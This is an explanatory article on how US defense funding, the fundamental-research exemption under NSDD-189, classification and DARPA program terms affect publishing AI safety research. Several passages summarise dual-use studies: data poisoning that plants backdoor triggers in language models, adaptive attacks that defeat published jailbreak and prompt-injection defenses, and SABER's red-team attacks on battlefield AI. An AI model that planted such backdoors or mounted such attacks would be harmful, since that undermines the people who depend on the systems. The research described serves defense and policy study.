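# Publishing AI safety research paid for by US defense agencies: the fundamental-research exemption and its limits

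## How defense agencies fund research and what AI safety researchers expect to publish

The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, or in recent official documents the Department of War) funds more research and development than any other part of the federal government, with half of the federal total in fiscal year 2024 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Some of the money pays for AI safety research, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from behaving in ways their makers and users did not intend. University teams who do this work generally expect to publish it, but a defense sponsor sometimes has reasons to hold results back.

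Since 1985, federal policy has held that unclassified fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results people in the field ordinarily publish and share, should stay as free of restrictions as possible. The fundamental-research exemption excludes the results of such research from export controls. Both protections have limits, and a project's freedom from restrictions depends partly on who funds it, which part of the budget the money comes from, and the type of agreement.

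### Who pays

The best-known sponsor is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, or DARPA. It runs no laboratories, and its program managers instead choose a problem, write a program around it and pay outside organizations, called performers, to do the work. *Federal budget authority for National defense (050) R&D and R&D plant*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, lists the agency's research budget as about $4.1 billion for fiscal 2025, with $4.6 billion proposed for 2026.

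DARPA usually invites proposals through a "broad agency announcement" (BAA), a call for research ideas rather than an order for a specified product. A current example is the *Defense Sciences Office (DSO) Office-wide BAA* (2026), in which DARPA asks for "revolutionary advances" and excludes work that would mainly improve existing practice. A team first sends a short summary or abstract. DARPA then encourages or discourages a full proposal, but the team may submit one either way. DARPA negotiates the award only after selecting the proposal, so a researcher can work on an idea for months before seeing the final terms.

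Each of the older military services also has an office that funds outside science: the Office of Naval Research, the Army Research Office and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. The three offices jointly run a program for university teams. Newsroom America's *Department of War Awards $150 Million to 20 University Research Teams* (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced awards in October 2026 that average $7.5 million over five years and involve 57 academic institutions. The offices received 451 short white papers and invited 74 full proposals. The program funds basic research in many disciplines, so AI researchers compete with those in other fields for the money.

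The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) was an early sponsor of AI security research, though it is not strictly a defense agency. It belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and works for the intelligence agencies, several of which are part of the Pentagon. Its TrojAI program looks for ways to detect hidden malicious behavior in a finished AI system before anyone deploys it (AFCEA, *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*). More recently, IARPA (2026) announced five AI-focused efforts meant to produce capabilities "directly applicable to mission needs", which sounds more like building tools than writing papers.

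### Budget categories 6.1, 6.2 and 6.3

The Pentagon sorts its research and development money by type of work, using eight codes from 6.1 to 6.8. The first three make up the science and technology budget, which the Congressional Research Service puts at $18.9 billion in fiscal 2025, or 13% of the total. Most of the rest goes to developing, testing and upgrading particular military systems. In the examples below, the dollar figures come from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the Pentagon's line-by-line budget book, and the AI projects are invented.

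| Category | Character of the work | What an AI safety project might do | Fiscal 2025 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1, basic research | Seeks understanding, with no particular product in view | Work out why a model trained on tampered data learns a hidden trigger | $2.7 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 6.2, applied research | Looks for a way to meet a recognized need | Develop a method that finds such triggers in image-recognition software | $6.2 billion | $6.1 billion |
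| 6.3, advanced technology development | Builds components and prototypes and tries them out | Test the method on a prototype drone in a field exercise | $9.8 billion | $17.4 billion |

The request, which Congress does not have to follow, would cut funding for basic research by a fifth from its 2025 level. It would raise funding for 6.3, the category furthest from ordinary university science, by nearly four fifths.

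Defense agencies fund AI work in all three categories. In fiscal 2026, the Army's separate lines for artificial intelligence and machine learning had $17.0 million in 6.1, $13.7 million in 6.2 and $37.5 million in 6.3. Its 2027 request has no money in any of these lines, though the work may have moved elsewhere in the budget. DARPA spreads its money in a similar way. HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities*, an entry in a commercial database of government spending, shows a 2026 request of $360.5 million for a basic research line. HigherGov's *Advanced Enabling Technologies* shows a 6.3 line of about the same size that includes AI and machine learning.

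The same budget book has Army lines labeled only "Classified Programs" in 6.2 and 6.3, but none in 6.1. An authorized official classifies information by determining that its disclosure could damage national security and marking it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Only people who hold a security clearance and need the information for their work may see it. Classification applies to information, so a project can handle some classified material and still produce other, unclassified results.

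### The four award instruments

Money reaches a performer through a legal agreement, the award instrument, and there are four main kinds.

A grant supports research for a public purpose, and the agency expects to leave the work largely to the recipient. A cooperative agreement has the same purpose, but agency staff expect to take a substantial part in the work. A procurement contract buys something for the government's own use, such as a vehicle, a study or a piece of software. The federal contracting rules and their defense supplement, known as DFARS, apply to these contracts and add many standard clauses. The fourth kind of agreement is called an "other transaction". Congress created it so that agencies could make agreements outside most of the contracting rules, and the two sides negotiate many of the terms. The Pentagon has one version for research and another for prototypes.

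The sponsors favor different instruments. The Office of Naval Research's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program*, its call for university teams, offers only grants. The Defense Sciences Office call offers only the other three instruments. DARPA's *SABER* solicitation, for a program on the security of battlefield AI, allows only a procurement contract or an other transaction.

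The funding instrument affects publication because it contains any restrictive terms, but the type of instrument alone does not determine how freely a team can publish. DARPA's instructions to proposers list other transactions for fundamental research separately from those for non-fundamental research, so two teams with the same kind of agreement can have different freedom to publish. A university may also be a subawardee under a company that holds the main award, in which case it has to check the company's terms as well as the government's.

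### Two kinds of safety result

Interpretability research tries to explain why an AI system behaves as it does by studying its internal workings or its behavior. For example, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asked a Claude model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They traced the activity inside the model and found a group of features (patterns of activity that correspond to concepts) that represented Texas and lay on the path between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". When they suppressed these features and put in those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

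Swapping the pattern showed that it affected the answer. A pattern that is active when the model represents Texas might otherwise have nothing to do with the answer. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the research agenda for a program the agency announced with the National Science Foundation in June 2026, calls for this kind of causal evidence on the ground that many current methods offer only correlations. The technique still needs a lot of work, though. Lindsey and colleagues reported that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

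Adversarial robustness is an AI system's ability to keep working as intended under deliberate attack. The clearest results in this field are often successful attacks. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues trained language models on text that included documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. This can teach a model to produce gibberish whenever it meets the phrase, a hidden response called a backdoor. About 250 of these documents were enough for every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

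If a fixed number of manipulated files is enough to poison a model, the model's size offers little protection. Before this result, it was natural to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. The experiment used a harmless behavior and models well below the largest in use, so it is unclear how far the pattern extends. DARPA nonetheless treats the threat as real and warns in its agenda that a "trivially small, constant number of manipulated files" can create backdoors.

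### How such work normally comes out

Most papers in the field appear first as preprints on arXiv, a free online archive that screens submissions but does not peer-review them. Many then go to a large machine-learning conference, such as NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, where reviewers assess them months later. By then, other groups may already have built on the preprint. Authors often release their code too, and sometimes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does.

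AI safety researchers can publish a finding without releasing everything used to produce it. Anthropic published the Dallas study on its own website but kept the model's weights private. Two months later it released an open-source version of the tracing tools for smaller models whose weights anyone can download. Companies hold back weights for commercial reasons, and researchers sometimes withhold details that would help an attacker. Still, researchers normally expect a safety finding to become public soon, with enough detail for others to check it.

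The released tools are most obviously useful for replication. An outside group cannot repeat the Dallas experiment on the original model, but it can use the tools to test whether the same method works on another model.

Scrutiny can also overturn a result that replicates. Thomas Heap and colleagues did something like this in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). A sparse autoencoder is a popular tool for breaking a model's internal activity into features that people can label. The team took an openly released family of models, replaced the trained weights with random numbers, and ran the tool again. An automated scoring method rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from the trained models. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that the tool has found something the model learned. The team needed access to a model's weights to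 run this check and could not have done it from a paper alone.

In robustness research the need is sharper still. A defense can look strong simply because nobody capable has tried to break it. Milad Nasr and colleagues, in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), took twelve published defenses against attempts to make language models ignore their instructions or safety training. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new team designed attacks with each defense in mind and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Had a sponsor kept those twelve defenses private, their users might have gone on trusting them. (An attacker can read the papers too, which is the usual argument on the other side.)

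Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which compete with one another, contributed to that study. This suggests another reason to publish, which is that a safety method does the most good when every developer can use it. Any company that trains on text from the web has to worry about poisoned documents, whoever paid for the research that exposed the problem. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organization, has argued for open-access resources, standardized benchmarks and a shared repository of techniques in AI explainability. DARPA says that success for its program will include "shared tools, common standards, and credible, verifiable benchmarks", which are hard to create in private.

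### Why the question has become practical

In July 2025 the White House (2025) published *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of policies for federal agencies. The plan noted that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model hard to predict and hard to use where lives are at stake. It therefore called for a DARPA-led technology development program on interpretability, adversarial robustness and AI control (methods for keeping a system within the bounds its operators set). DARPA was to work with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI systems.

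Safety researchers had reason to welcome the proposal. Joe O'Brien of IAPS, an AI policy institute, called it "great to see" and hoped it would also cover topics that industry neglects. But the plan's recommendations on interpretability, control and robustness do not specify whether the results should be public. The closest general rule, in a separate passage on science, would require federally funded researchers to disclose only certain datasets, and only if these are "non-proprietary" and "non-sensitive". Because a defense agency is in the lead, researchers who want to work on these problems with federal money now have to ask what the sponsor could stop them from publishing.

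Publication can run into five kinds of restriction:

- Classification bars release of the information to anyone without a clearance and a need to know.
- A contract clause can require the performer to show the sponsor a paper before publication, or to get the sponsor's permission.
- A marking as controlled unclassified information, or CUI, covers material that is not secret but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect.
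- Export controls can require a government license before a researcher shares certain technology with foreign nationals, even inside the United States.
- Limits on participants can keep some people off a project because of their citizenship or foreign ties.

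## NSDD-189 and the policy that unclassified research stays open

Ronald Reagan set the policy on fundamental research in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which is about a page long and which he signed on September 21, 1985. Under the directive, agencies were to classify information if national security required control, and could put no other restriction on unclassified work unless a statute provided for it. Contract clauses, information markings and limits on participants all have to fit with this policy, and some fit badly.

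### The disputes behind the directive

In the late 1970s, US officials increasingly worried that the Soviet Union was using American science to build weapons. One of the first disputes was over cryptography, where academic researchers had just started to publish methods that now protect internet payments. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the government, warned a professional society that publishing such papers might violate the arms-export rules. In 1981 a study group of academics and agency officials recommended a voluntary system for authors to send the agency their papers before publishing them.

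Shortly before an optical engineering conference in San Diego in August 1982, the Pentagon objected to unclassified papers scheduled for presentation, and authors withdrew more than 100 of them.

By then the Pentagon, the National Science Foundation, and several scientific societies and private foundations were paying for a study of the problem. A National Academies panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, published the results that fall in what is still called the Corson report. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) quotes the panel's account of the dispute, in which senior officials wanted tighter controls on scientific communication, including journal papers and face-to-face meetings, and scientists feared the controls would slow their work.

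The panel found that much American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to this. Reagan's directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), repeats that finding in its background section and warns that the problem might grow as universities, industry and government worked together more closely.

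Corson's panel left room for a small gray area between open and classified research. A field belonged there only if it moved quickly from basic science to application, had direct military uses, and could soon give the Soviet Union a significant benefit. The United States also had to be the only source of the knowledge, or share it only with friendly countries that guarded it equally well. In such a field, the panel would have let a sponsor exclude nationals of certain countries and see manuscripts at the same time as the journal. The sponsor could ask for changes within 60 days but not order them. Much of today's AI safety research would fall outside this gray area because people in many countries can study the same openly released models.

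Reagan's directive has no gray area. Information is either classified or, statutes aside, free.

### What the text covers

The directive's test for fundamental research is whether the results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". It contrasts such work with proprietary research and with industrial development, design and production, where people ordinarily withhold results for commercial or security reasons. The definition therefore depends on a field's publishing customs, not on how sensitive a particular finding is. Most interpretability and robustness research easily meets the test. The definition is a little circular, though, because if sponsors or companies restrict a line of research for long enough, its results stop being the kind that people ordinarily publish.

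The policy applies to federally funded work at "colleges, universities, and laboratories". The directive does not define a laboratory, so it is not entirely clear whether the policy covers a small nonprofit or a company that does AI safety research. The Pentagon's later definition partly resolves this by including basic research in industry.

Classification is the only control that the directive itself provides. An agency must decide before making an award whether classification is appropriate, and then review its awards periodically. Secrecy therefore requires a formal decision, for which an official must take responsibility under government-wide rules. Making that decision is harder than phoning conference organizers a few days before the event.

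The last sentence of NSDD-189 forbids restrictions on the conduct or reporting of unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a 1986 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called this phrase a loophole. The article drew on a memorandum that the administration had sent to Cabinet officers with the directive. The memorandum emphasized that agencies could still control unclassified information wherever Congress had given them the authority, and did not mention the need for openness or for caution in using these powers.

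Agencies already had plenty of such authority in 1985. Export-control laws covered technical information as well as goods. Under the Atomic Energy Act, much information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it is created, and the Invention Secrecy Act lets the government order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret. In 1983 Congress had also allowed the Pentagon to withhold from the public certain technical data it held that could not lawfully be exported without a license. The critics argued that Congress could make the exception as wide as it wanted.

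### Who can enforce it

NSDD-189 is a presidential directive to executive agencies. It binds them until a president revokes or replaces it, which requires no vote in Congress. It provides no appeal procedure and no remedy for a researcher whose sponsor disregards it. Courts have usually refused to let private parties enforce presidential directives that rest on no statute, so a researcher has no evident right to sue under this one.

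NSDD-189 is most useful before anyone signs an agreement. According to COGR, an association of research universities, institutions have cited the directive over the years when negotiating award terms. A university's contract office can point to it and ask the agency to strike a clause that restricts publication. Once the university accepts the clause, it is bound by it, probably even if the clause conflicts with presidential policy.

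The federal contracting rules contain a version of this policy with more legal weight, because such regulations have the force of law. Under *Contractor's release, publication, and use of data*, agencies may not restrict the conduct or reporting of unclassified basic or applied research in contracts with universities, again except as statutes provide. But the subpart's opening scope provision exempts the Pentagon from nearly all of the subpart, so a team with a defense contract has to look to DFARS instead.

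The civilian rule also has an exception for software. An agency may restrict the release of a program that has been, or is meant to be, developed "to the point of practical application" without this counting as a restriction on reporting the research. An AI safety team could therefore be free to publish a paper on a method for detecting backdoors while the agency holds back the working detector. NSDD-189 does not make this distinction, perhaps because few people in 1985 thought of code as a research result.

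### What the Pentagon told its program managers

In November 2001, after the September 11 attacks, Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, wrote to former defense secretary Harold Brown that the directive remained in effect. Agencies still tightened the terms of the research they funded. *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research* (Aftergood, 2008) quotes Jacques Gansler and Alice Gast, two leaders of a National Research Council committee, who said that many institutions had reported more limits on publishing and on who could take part. They were also concerned that agencies were labeling a growing number of projects "sensitive but unclassified".

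John Young, the under secretary of defense for acquisition, responded with a memorandum in June 2008. In May 2010 his successor, Ashton Carter, issued a firmer one, the Department of Defense's *Fundamental Research* (2010), with Young's memorandum and NSDD-189 attached. Aftergood (2010), in *DoD Affirms Policy on Open Research*, could not tell what prompted the second memorandum so soon after the first.

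Young and Carter both treated the problem as one of management. Program managers and contracting staff, they thought, were adding restrictions because they did not understand the policy or because they settled the nature of a project too late. Both men therefore gave practical instructions:

- Decide whether the work is fundamental research before issuing the solicitation, and indicate this in the solicitation itself.
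- Put any restriction on publication, or any security review, explicitly into the terms of the award, and keep those terms consistent with the solicitation.
- Watch the project as it goes along, in case the character of the research changes.
- Send decisions to control research on a university campus to the top of the military department or defense agency, where the official in charge has to review them personally.

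The second instruction is probably the most useful to researchers. If a solicitation describes the work as fundamental but the draft award requires permission to publish, the team can object by citing the Pentagon's own policy.

Carter also closed some gaps that Young had left. Young had written that awards should not become subject to export controls or publication restrictions "with rare exceptions", and Carter called for senior management to approve any exception beforehand. He told staff not to structure or manage unclassified fundamental research in a way that would bring it under export controls. If a university does fundamental research under a company's contract, the Pentagon has to make sure that the restrictions on the company do not pass down to the university. Carter also allowed program managers to use money from category 6.3 and above for unrestricted research if they judged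 this worthwhile.

Both memoranda use a definition of "contracted fundamental research" that dates from 1987. It covers all work funded from 6.1, whether a university or a company does it, but it covers applied research funded from 6.2 only if a university does it on campus, which excludes companies. The university's 6.2 work loses this status in "rare and exceptional circumstances" where it is highly likely to disclose the performance of military systems or manufacturing methods critical to defense, and the parties have recorded the restrictions in the award.

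The memoranda weakened Reagan's policy in one respect. His exception covered only statutes, but Young and Carter each extended it to regulations and executive orders, and the Pentagon can write some of the regulations itself. The rules on controlled unclassified information, for example, rest on an executive order that President Obama signed less than six months after Carter's memorandum. They fit the Pentagon's wording more easily than Reagan's, although some of the categories also have a basis in statute. The wider wording was partly just realistic, because a president can override an earlier president's directive by executive order. That justification is weaker for regulations that an agency writes for itself.

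The Pentagon's more recent guidance on fundamental research serves a different purpose, which is to screen proposals for foreign influence. A 2023 policy requires staff to do this review, and the Department of War's *Component Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* (2026) sets out how. After selecting a project for a possible award, program managers look at the foreign funding, patents, affiliations and recruitment ties of its key people. They may have to require changes before funding it. They consider past publications only as evidence of who has worked with whom. A shared paper is not enough on its own to deny funding, and the matrix does not give reviewers a say over what the project will publish.

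### When results can be classified

Executive Order 13526, which Obama signed in 2009, sets the conditions for classifying information. The information must belong to the government, be under its control, or have been produced by or for it. It must also fall into one of eight categories, and an official with the proper authority must be able to describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify information should not classify it.

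Two of the categories could cover AI safety research. One is scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the other includes the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems relating to national security. Suppose a team finds an image pattern that makes the targeting software in a particular military drone ignore a vehicle. An official could easily describe the damage that would result if an enemy learned of it. It would be much harder to justify classifying a general finding about how models store facts or how many poisoned documents it takes to corrupt one, because researchers without government funding can discover the same thing.

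The order itself bars officials from classifying basic scientific research information that is "not clearly related to the national security". This rule does not mention applied research, which NSDD-189 covers equally, and it does not stop officials from classifying basic research that is clearly related to national security.

Agencies can also classify research after it has begun, which is presumably why Reagan required them to review their awards periodically. Under the executive order, contractors or grantees who produce something they believe needs classifying must protect it and promptly send it to the responsible agency, which then has 30 days to decide.

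A decision to classify could severely disrupt a university group. Members without a clearance would lose access to their own results, and a student might lose a thesis chapter. To keep such cases rare, Carter told the Pentagon that fundamental research awards should not involve classified information except in exceptional circumstances. If the team has already posted a preprint, classification can achieve little because other people have copies.

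The government's authority over the results of a grant is less clear. Universities normally own the data their researchers produce under grants, and a university could argue that research the government merely supports is not information produced "for" it. The government has a stronger case under a procurement contract, because it is buying the research.

The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, commits agencies to "avoiding and working to roll back over-classification that unnecessarily constrains participation". The passage is about bringing experts into national security work, and it includes no commitment to let them publish more.

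### Whether the policy still holds

There is no public record of a president revoking NSDD-189. In May 2025 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the directive's principles "largely govern federal research policy today". It also noted that JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, had reviewed the principles in 2024. JASON concluded that they remained valid, although much had changed since 1985, including the rise of China and the growing military importance of commercial technology.

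The Pentagon also still relies on the directive. Its decision matrix, dated March 9 according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* (2026), cites NSDD-189 for the definition of fundamental research. The matrix omits the contrast with proprietary and product work, but there is no sign that the Pentagon meant to change the definition's scope.

Recent changes have concentrated on foreign ties. In January 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, issued a memorandum on research security. The Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* lists its main steps, including a ban on fundamental research awards to companies on a list of Chinese military companies, a shared database of risk reviews, and automated vetting. None of the announced steps restricts publication, and neither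 do the seven research security measures in the August strategy, where the White House describes American research as open and more secure than before.

Congress has moved in the same direction. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), a defense bill for fiscal year 2027, would bar universities that do Pentagon-funded research from contracting with certain foreign governments and listed foreign entities without a waiver, starting in January 2028. AAU, an association of leading research universities, reported that the Armed Services Committee approved the bill 18 to 9 in June. AAU also reported that universities with more than $50 million a year in federal research funding would have to appoint a chief research security officer. The contract ban may not become law. AIP, a federation of physics societies, reported in December 2025 that the final text of the previous year's bill left out a similar Senate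 provision.

### How the loophole has worked in practice

Critics in 1986 feared that agencies would use statutes to control unclassified research. Export controls were the obvious way to do so, but the fundamental-research exemption, which has its own conditions, has mostly kept agencies from using them on published results.

Congress has instead used its power to limit whom researchers may work with. AAU lists several recent defense acts that do this. The act for fiscal year 2025 bars the Pentagon from funding fundamental research that universities conduct with institutions on a government list, and the following year's act extended the limit. Reagan's directive protects the conduct of research as well as its reporting, so these laws restrict something that would otherwise be free, but the directive's exception for statutes allows this. The critics were right about how much that exception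 permits, although Congress has not mainly restricted publication.

The Department of War has sometimes gone further than the statutes. Its matrix separates what the law prohibits from what the department's own memoranda prohibit. The law's funding ban on collaboration refers to one list of foreign institutions, and the memoranda extend the ban to thirteen lists. The department can answer that it is choosing whom to fund, and that a 2021 presidential memorandum on foreign interference in research supports the choice. But a departmental memorandum is not a statute, and the extra lists are hard to reconcile with the plain words of NSDD-189.

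The statutory exception also explains little of what happened after 2001. No single statute defined "sensitive but unclassified", and Young would have had little need to order his own department to follow the policy if its staff had only been applying the law. The staff seem to have neglected the directive more than they exploited the exception in its last sentence.

The larger loophole is probably the definition of fundamental research. NSDD-189 protects only fundamental research, so a sponsor that wants restrictions can decide that a project is something else. The National Academies have noted that the Pentagon created "contractual mechanisms" to ensure that it does not treat projects involving controlled unclassified information as fundamental research. This complies with the directive because the sponsor restricts nothing that it calls fundamental, but a team's freedom to publish can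 then depend on how the agency categorizes the project before the research starts.

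## How an agency decides whether a project is fundamental research

Agencies normally decide whether a project is fundamental research before they sign the award, and researchers have limited say in the decision. DARPA is a useful example because it runs two programs on the security of AI systems and has treated them in opposite ways. It explains the procedure in its standing instructions for teams seeking a grant or cooperative agreement. It last updated these instructions in July 2025 and treats them as part of every broad agency announcement.

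### From solicitation to award

DARPA first states in the solicitation what kind of work it expects, using either an open or a restrictive wording. In the open wording, found in its standing instructions, DARPA expects that fundamental research can meet the program's goals and "does not anticipate applying publication restrictions of any kind" to awards for such research. DARPA used the restrictive wording in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), telling teams to expect to need its permission to publish. If a program's announcement conflicts with the general web pages, the announcement prevails.

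Even the open wording records only what DARPA expects on the day of publication, and it covers only awards "for fundamental research". It does not protect a team if DARPA later decides that the team's project is not fundamental research.

The team then states in its proposal whether it believes the work is fundamental and describes the results it intends to produce. Suppose a university group wants to build a detector for backdoors in image-recognition software. It plans to study how backdoors show up in a model's internal activity, test the detector on openly released models, and finally try it on the targeting software of a particular military drone. Researchers ordinarily publish work like the first two tasks. The drone trial would measure how well a weapon resists attack, and it could change how DARPA sees the whole proposal. The group would be wise to describe the three tasks separately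 and name the public models and data it will use.

DARPA then decides, at its "sole discretion," whether the team's research is fundamental. It quotes the definition in NSDD-189 but adds no criteria of its own, so two program managers could reasonably disagree about the same proposal.

The instructions also provide no way to appeal a decision about whether a project is fundamental research. They do let an institution challenge DARPA's rejection of a fundamental research proposal over a researcher's foreign ties, and DARPA must then refer the dispute to the office of the under secretary for research and engineering for mediation. A university that disagrees about the status of its research can cite Carter's 2010 memorandum, which requires the head of the agency to review decisions to control research on campus. The university can ask whether that review took place, but it cannot force one.

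DARPA also chooses the award instrument. When it gives assistance rather than buying something, it mostly uses cooperative agreements instead of grants. The choice doesn't determine whether a project is fundamental research, but it has practical effects. For example, if DARPA ends a program early, it may keep paying a university's doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers for up to two semesters, but only under a grant or cooperative agreement.

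The instrument can also affect when negotiations happen. For SABER, DARPA attached model contracts to the solicitation and asked teams to return their edits with their proposals. A university that wanted a different publication clause therefore had to ask for it before it knew whether DARPA wanted the project.

Sometimes DARPA likes a proposal that does not qualify as fundamental, even though it issued the solicitation with fundamental research in mind. DARPA then has two ways to go ahead. It can work with the team to change the statement of work, the part of the agreement that lists the tasks, until the project qualifies. Otherwise the team has to accept restrictions to get the award. (It can also walk away, of course.)

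In the backdoor example, the obvious change is for the group to drop the drone trial and give its finished detector to a government laboratory, which would run the trial and keep the figures. The researchers could then publish the method and the results on open models. Neither they nor their readers would learn how the detector performs in the field, which may be what the researchers most wanted to know. Still, this change is usually worthwhile for a university, because a restriction on one task can easily spread to the rest of a project when the same students and computers handle everything.

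### Lead performers and subawardees

Parts of the same project can have different statuses. DARPA allows a subawardee's work to count as fundamental research when the lead performer's does not, and the reverse. For example, a defense company might lead a project to protect a drone's software and have a university study backdoors in open models. Or a university might lead the project, publish freely, and pay a company to test the method on a confidential product.

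This arrangement lets university researchers contribute to a restricted program and still publish, but it leaves them dependent on their partner. DARPA makes the lead performer responsible for explaining which parts of the proposal are fundamental and why. A company with little interest in publishing may not put much effort into that explanation, and the university may never see it. The university should ask to draft the explanation itself and have the resulting decision written into its own subaward, since a sentence in someone else's proposal is weak protection once the work has started.

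The separation also has to hold in practice. If the company sends the university test data from the drone, the university's results may reveal the drone's weaknesses, even though the university's task was to study models in general. It is safest for information to flow only from the open part of the project to the restricted part.

### The budget-category rule

The Pentagon can decide more mechanically, using the definition of "contracted fundamental research" that Young and Carter attached to their instructions. Whether a project qualifies depends on its budget category and where the work takes place.

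| Source of the money | University, on campus | Company |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1, basic research | Fundamental | Fundamental |
| 6.2, applied research | Fundamental, apart from the exception for military performance data | Not covered |
| 6.3 and above | Not covered | Not covered |

If the rule does not cover a project, the project may still be unrestricted. Officials have to decide by falling back on NSDD-189 and asking whether people ordinarily publish this kind of result.

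The rule is easy to apply because an administrator can look up the budget line and the place of work without understanding the science. It fits AI safety research less well, because companies do much of the leading interpretability work and often publish it. If the Pentagon used 6.2 funds to pay a company to study how a model stores facts, the project could easily meet the test in NSDD-189, but the rule would exclude it, even though it would cover the same study on a university campus.

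The 6.2 part of the rule mentions only universities, but DARPA groups nonprofit research institutions with universities and states that their work under its solicitations "will include effort categorized as fundamental research". An independent AI safety institute can therefore make a stronger case to DARPA that its work is fundamental research than the older definition suggests. However, DARPA wrote the quoted sentence mainly to introduce its checks on foreign influence, and it does not guarantee that any particular project will count as fundamental research.

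The exception for military performance data applies only if the parties have recorded the restrictions in the award. If they haven't, an official who becomes nervous about a paper halfway through a project can't rely on the exception.

The exception is fairly easy to apply to a drone. A table showing how often its software misses a vehicle in bad light gives a performance characteristic of a military system, while a finding about how language models represent the names of states does not. The exception is harder to apply to commercial models that the military also uses, because if a university finds a reliable way to make such a model ignore its instructions, the finding applies to the military's copy as well as everyone else's.

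The exception's wording may help the researchers. It concerns the performance of "military systems or manufacturing technologies that are unique and critical to defense". If "unique and critical to defense" describes the systems as well as the technologies, a flaw in a widely sold model should fall outside the exception. If it describes only the technologies, an official could argue that any system the military uses is a military system. The first reading makes more sense for commercial AI, because restricting one university's paper would not stop others from finding the same flaw.

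### SABER

DARPA announced SABER in March 2025 to find out whether an enemy could defeat AI-enabled weapons and vehicles under realistic conditions. Researchers had already published many attacks on AI models, but DARPA said most of these experiments gave the attacker too much access and control. The attacker could often read the model's weights and control its input exactly. On a battlefield, an attacker who prints a pattern meant to confuse a camera must cope with weather, glare and a moving target, and probably has no copy of the model.

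The program therefore pays teams to build attacks that work outside the laboratory. Several teams develop individual techniques, and another combines them into a toolkit. The techniques can use physical objects, network break-ins, sensor interference, or inputs designed to mislead a model. A government team then uses the toolkit in two nine-month exercises against systems that other defense programs supply. In one exercise it tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle, and in the other it tries to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance and strikes. The team starts with no passwords or model weights.

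DARPA measures success with this formula, in which a higher score means a better attack:

ARTE = 1 / (w₁P + w₂T + w₃C)

ARTE stands for "AI Red Team Effectiveness". P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled between zero and one, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ reflect how much each matters in a given exercise. Suppose the weights are one third each, and time and cost are both 0.5. If a drone normally completes 80% of its missions and an attack reduces this to 40%, P is 0.5 and the score is 2.0. If a better attack reduces it to 20%, P falls to 0.25 and the score rises to 2.4. This is a 20% improvement, which is DARPA's target for the sixth month of each exercise; the target for the ninth month is 40%.

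The main result of the program thus depends on how badly a military system performs under attack. It would be hard to publish P for a named drone without disclosing a performance characteristic of a military system, so the exception in the Pentagon's rule fits this part of SABER well. DARPA's solicitation borrows the exception's language but presents it as an expectation for the whole program, while the Pentagon's definition reserves the exception for "rare and exceptional circumstances".

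The resulting restriction is broader than the reason for it. DARPA expects awardees to seek its permission before publishing "any information or results relative to the program". That covers the drone figures, but also a better way to print patterns that resist glare, or a general method for attacking a model without seeing its weights. A team would have to ask before publishing either of these, even though it could probably describe them without mentioning the drone.

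DARPA expects SABER's work to take place at the unclassified, CUI and SECRET levels. A lead organization needs at least three senior managers who are US citizens with SECRET clearances and a plan for having approved facilities within 90 days of the award. Universities can apply, and DARPA encourages historically Black colleges and universities to do so, but few university AI groups could meet these conditions on their own.

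The security classification guide, which tells performers what information in the program is classified, is controlled unclassified information (CUI). DARPA strongly encouraged teams to read it before writing anything. To get a copy, an organization had to submit a score or assessment of its computer security by March 31, 2025, 19 days after the announcement and the same day abstracts were due. A lead organization could not share the guide with a subcontractor without checking that the subcontractor's systems were secure enough for CUI. A university might therefore have had to decide whether to join a team without seeing the rules on what it could publish.

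### AI Forge

AI Forge covers many of the same topics under very different terms. *AI Forge Program* (2026), the DARPA request for information that launched its university side, describes the work as "fundamental AI research" led by universities. DARPA planned projects, called Project Ventures, that would last up to a year and cost $750,000 to $3 million or more.

The topics for the first round of funding came from a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. DARPA lists 15 challenges, five in each of three areas. Several concern AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps and use software tools.

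| Interpretability | Control | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
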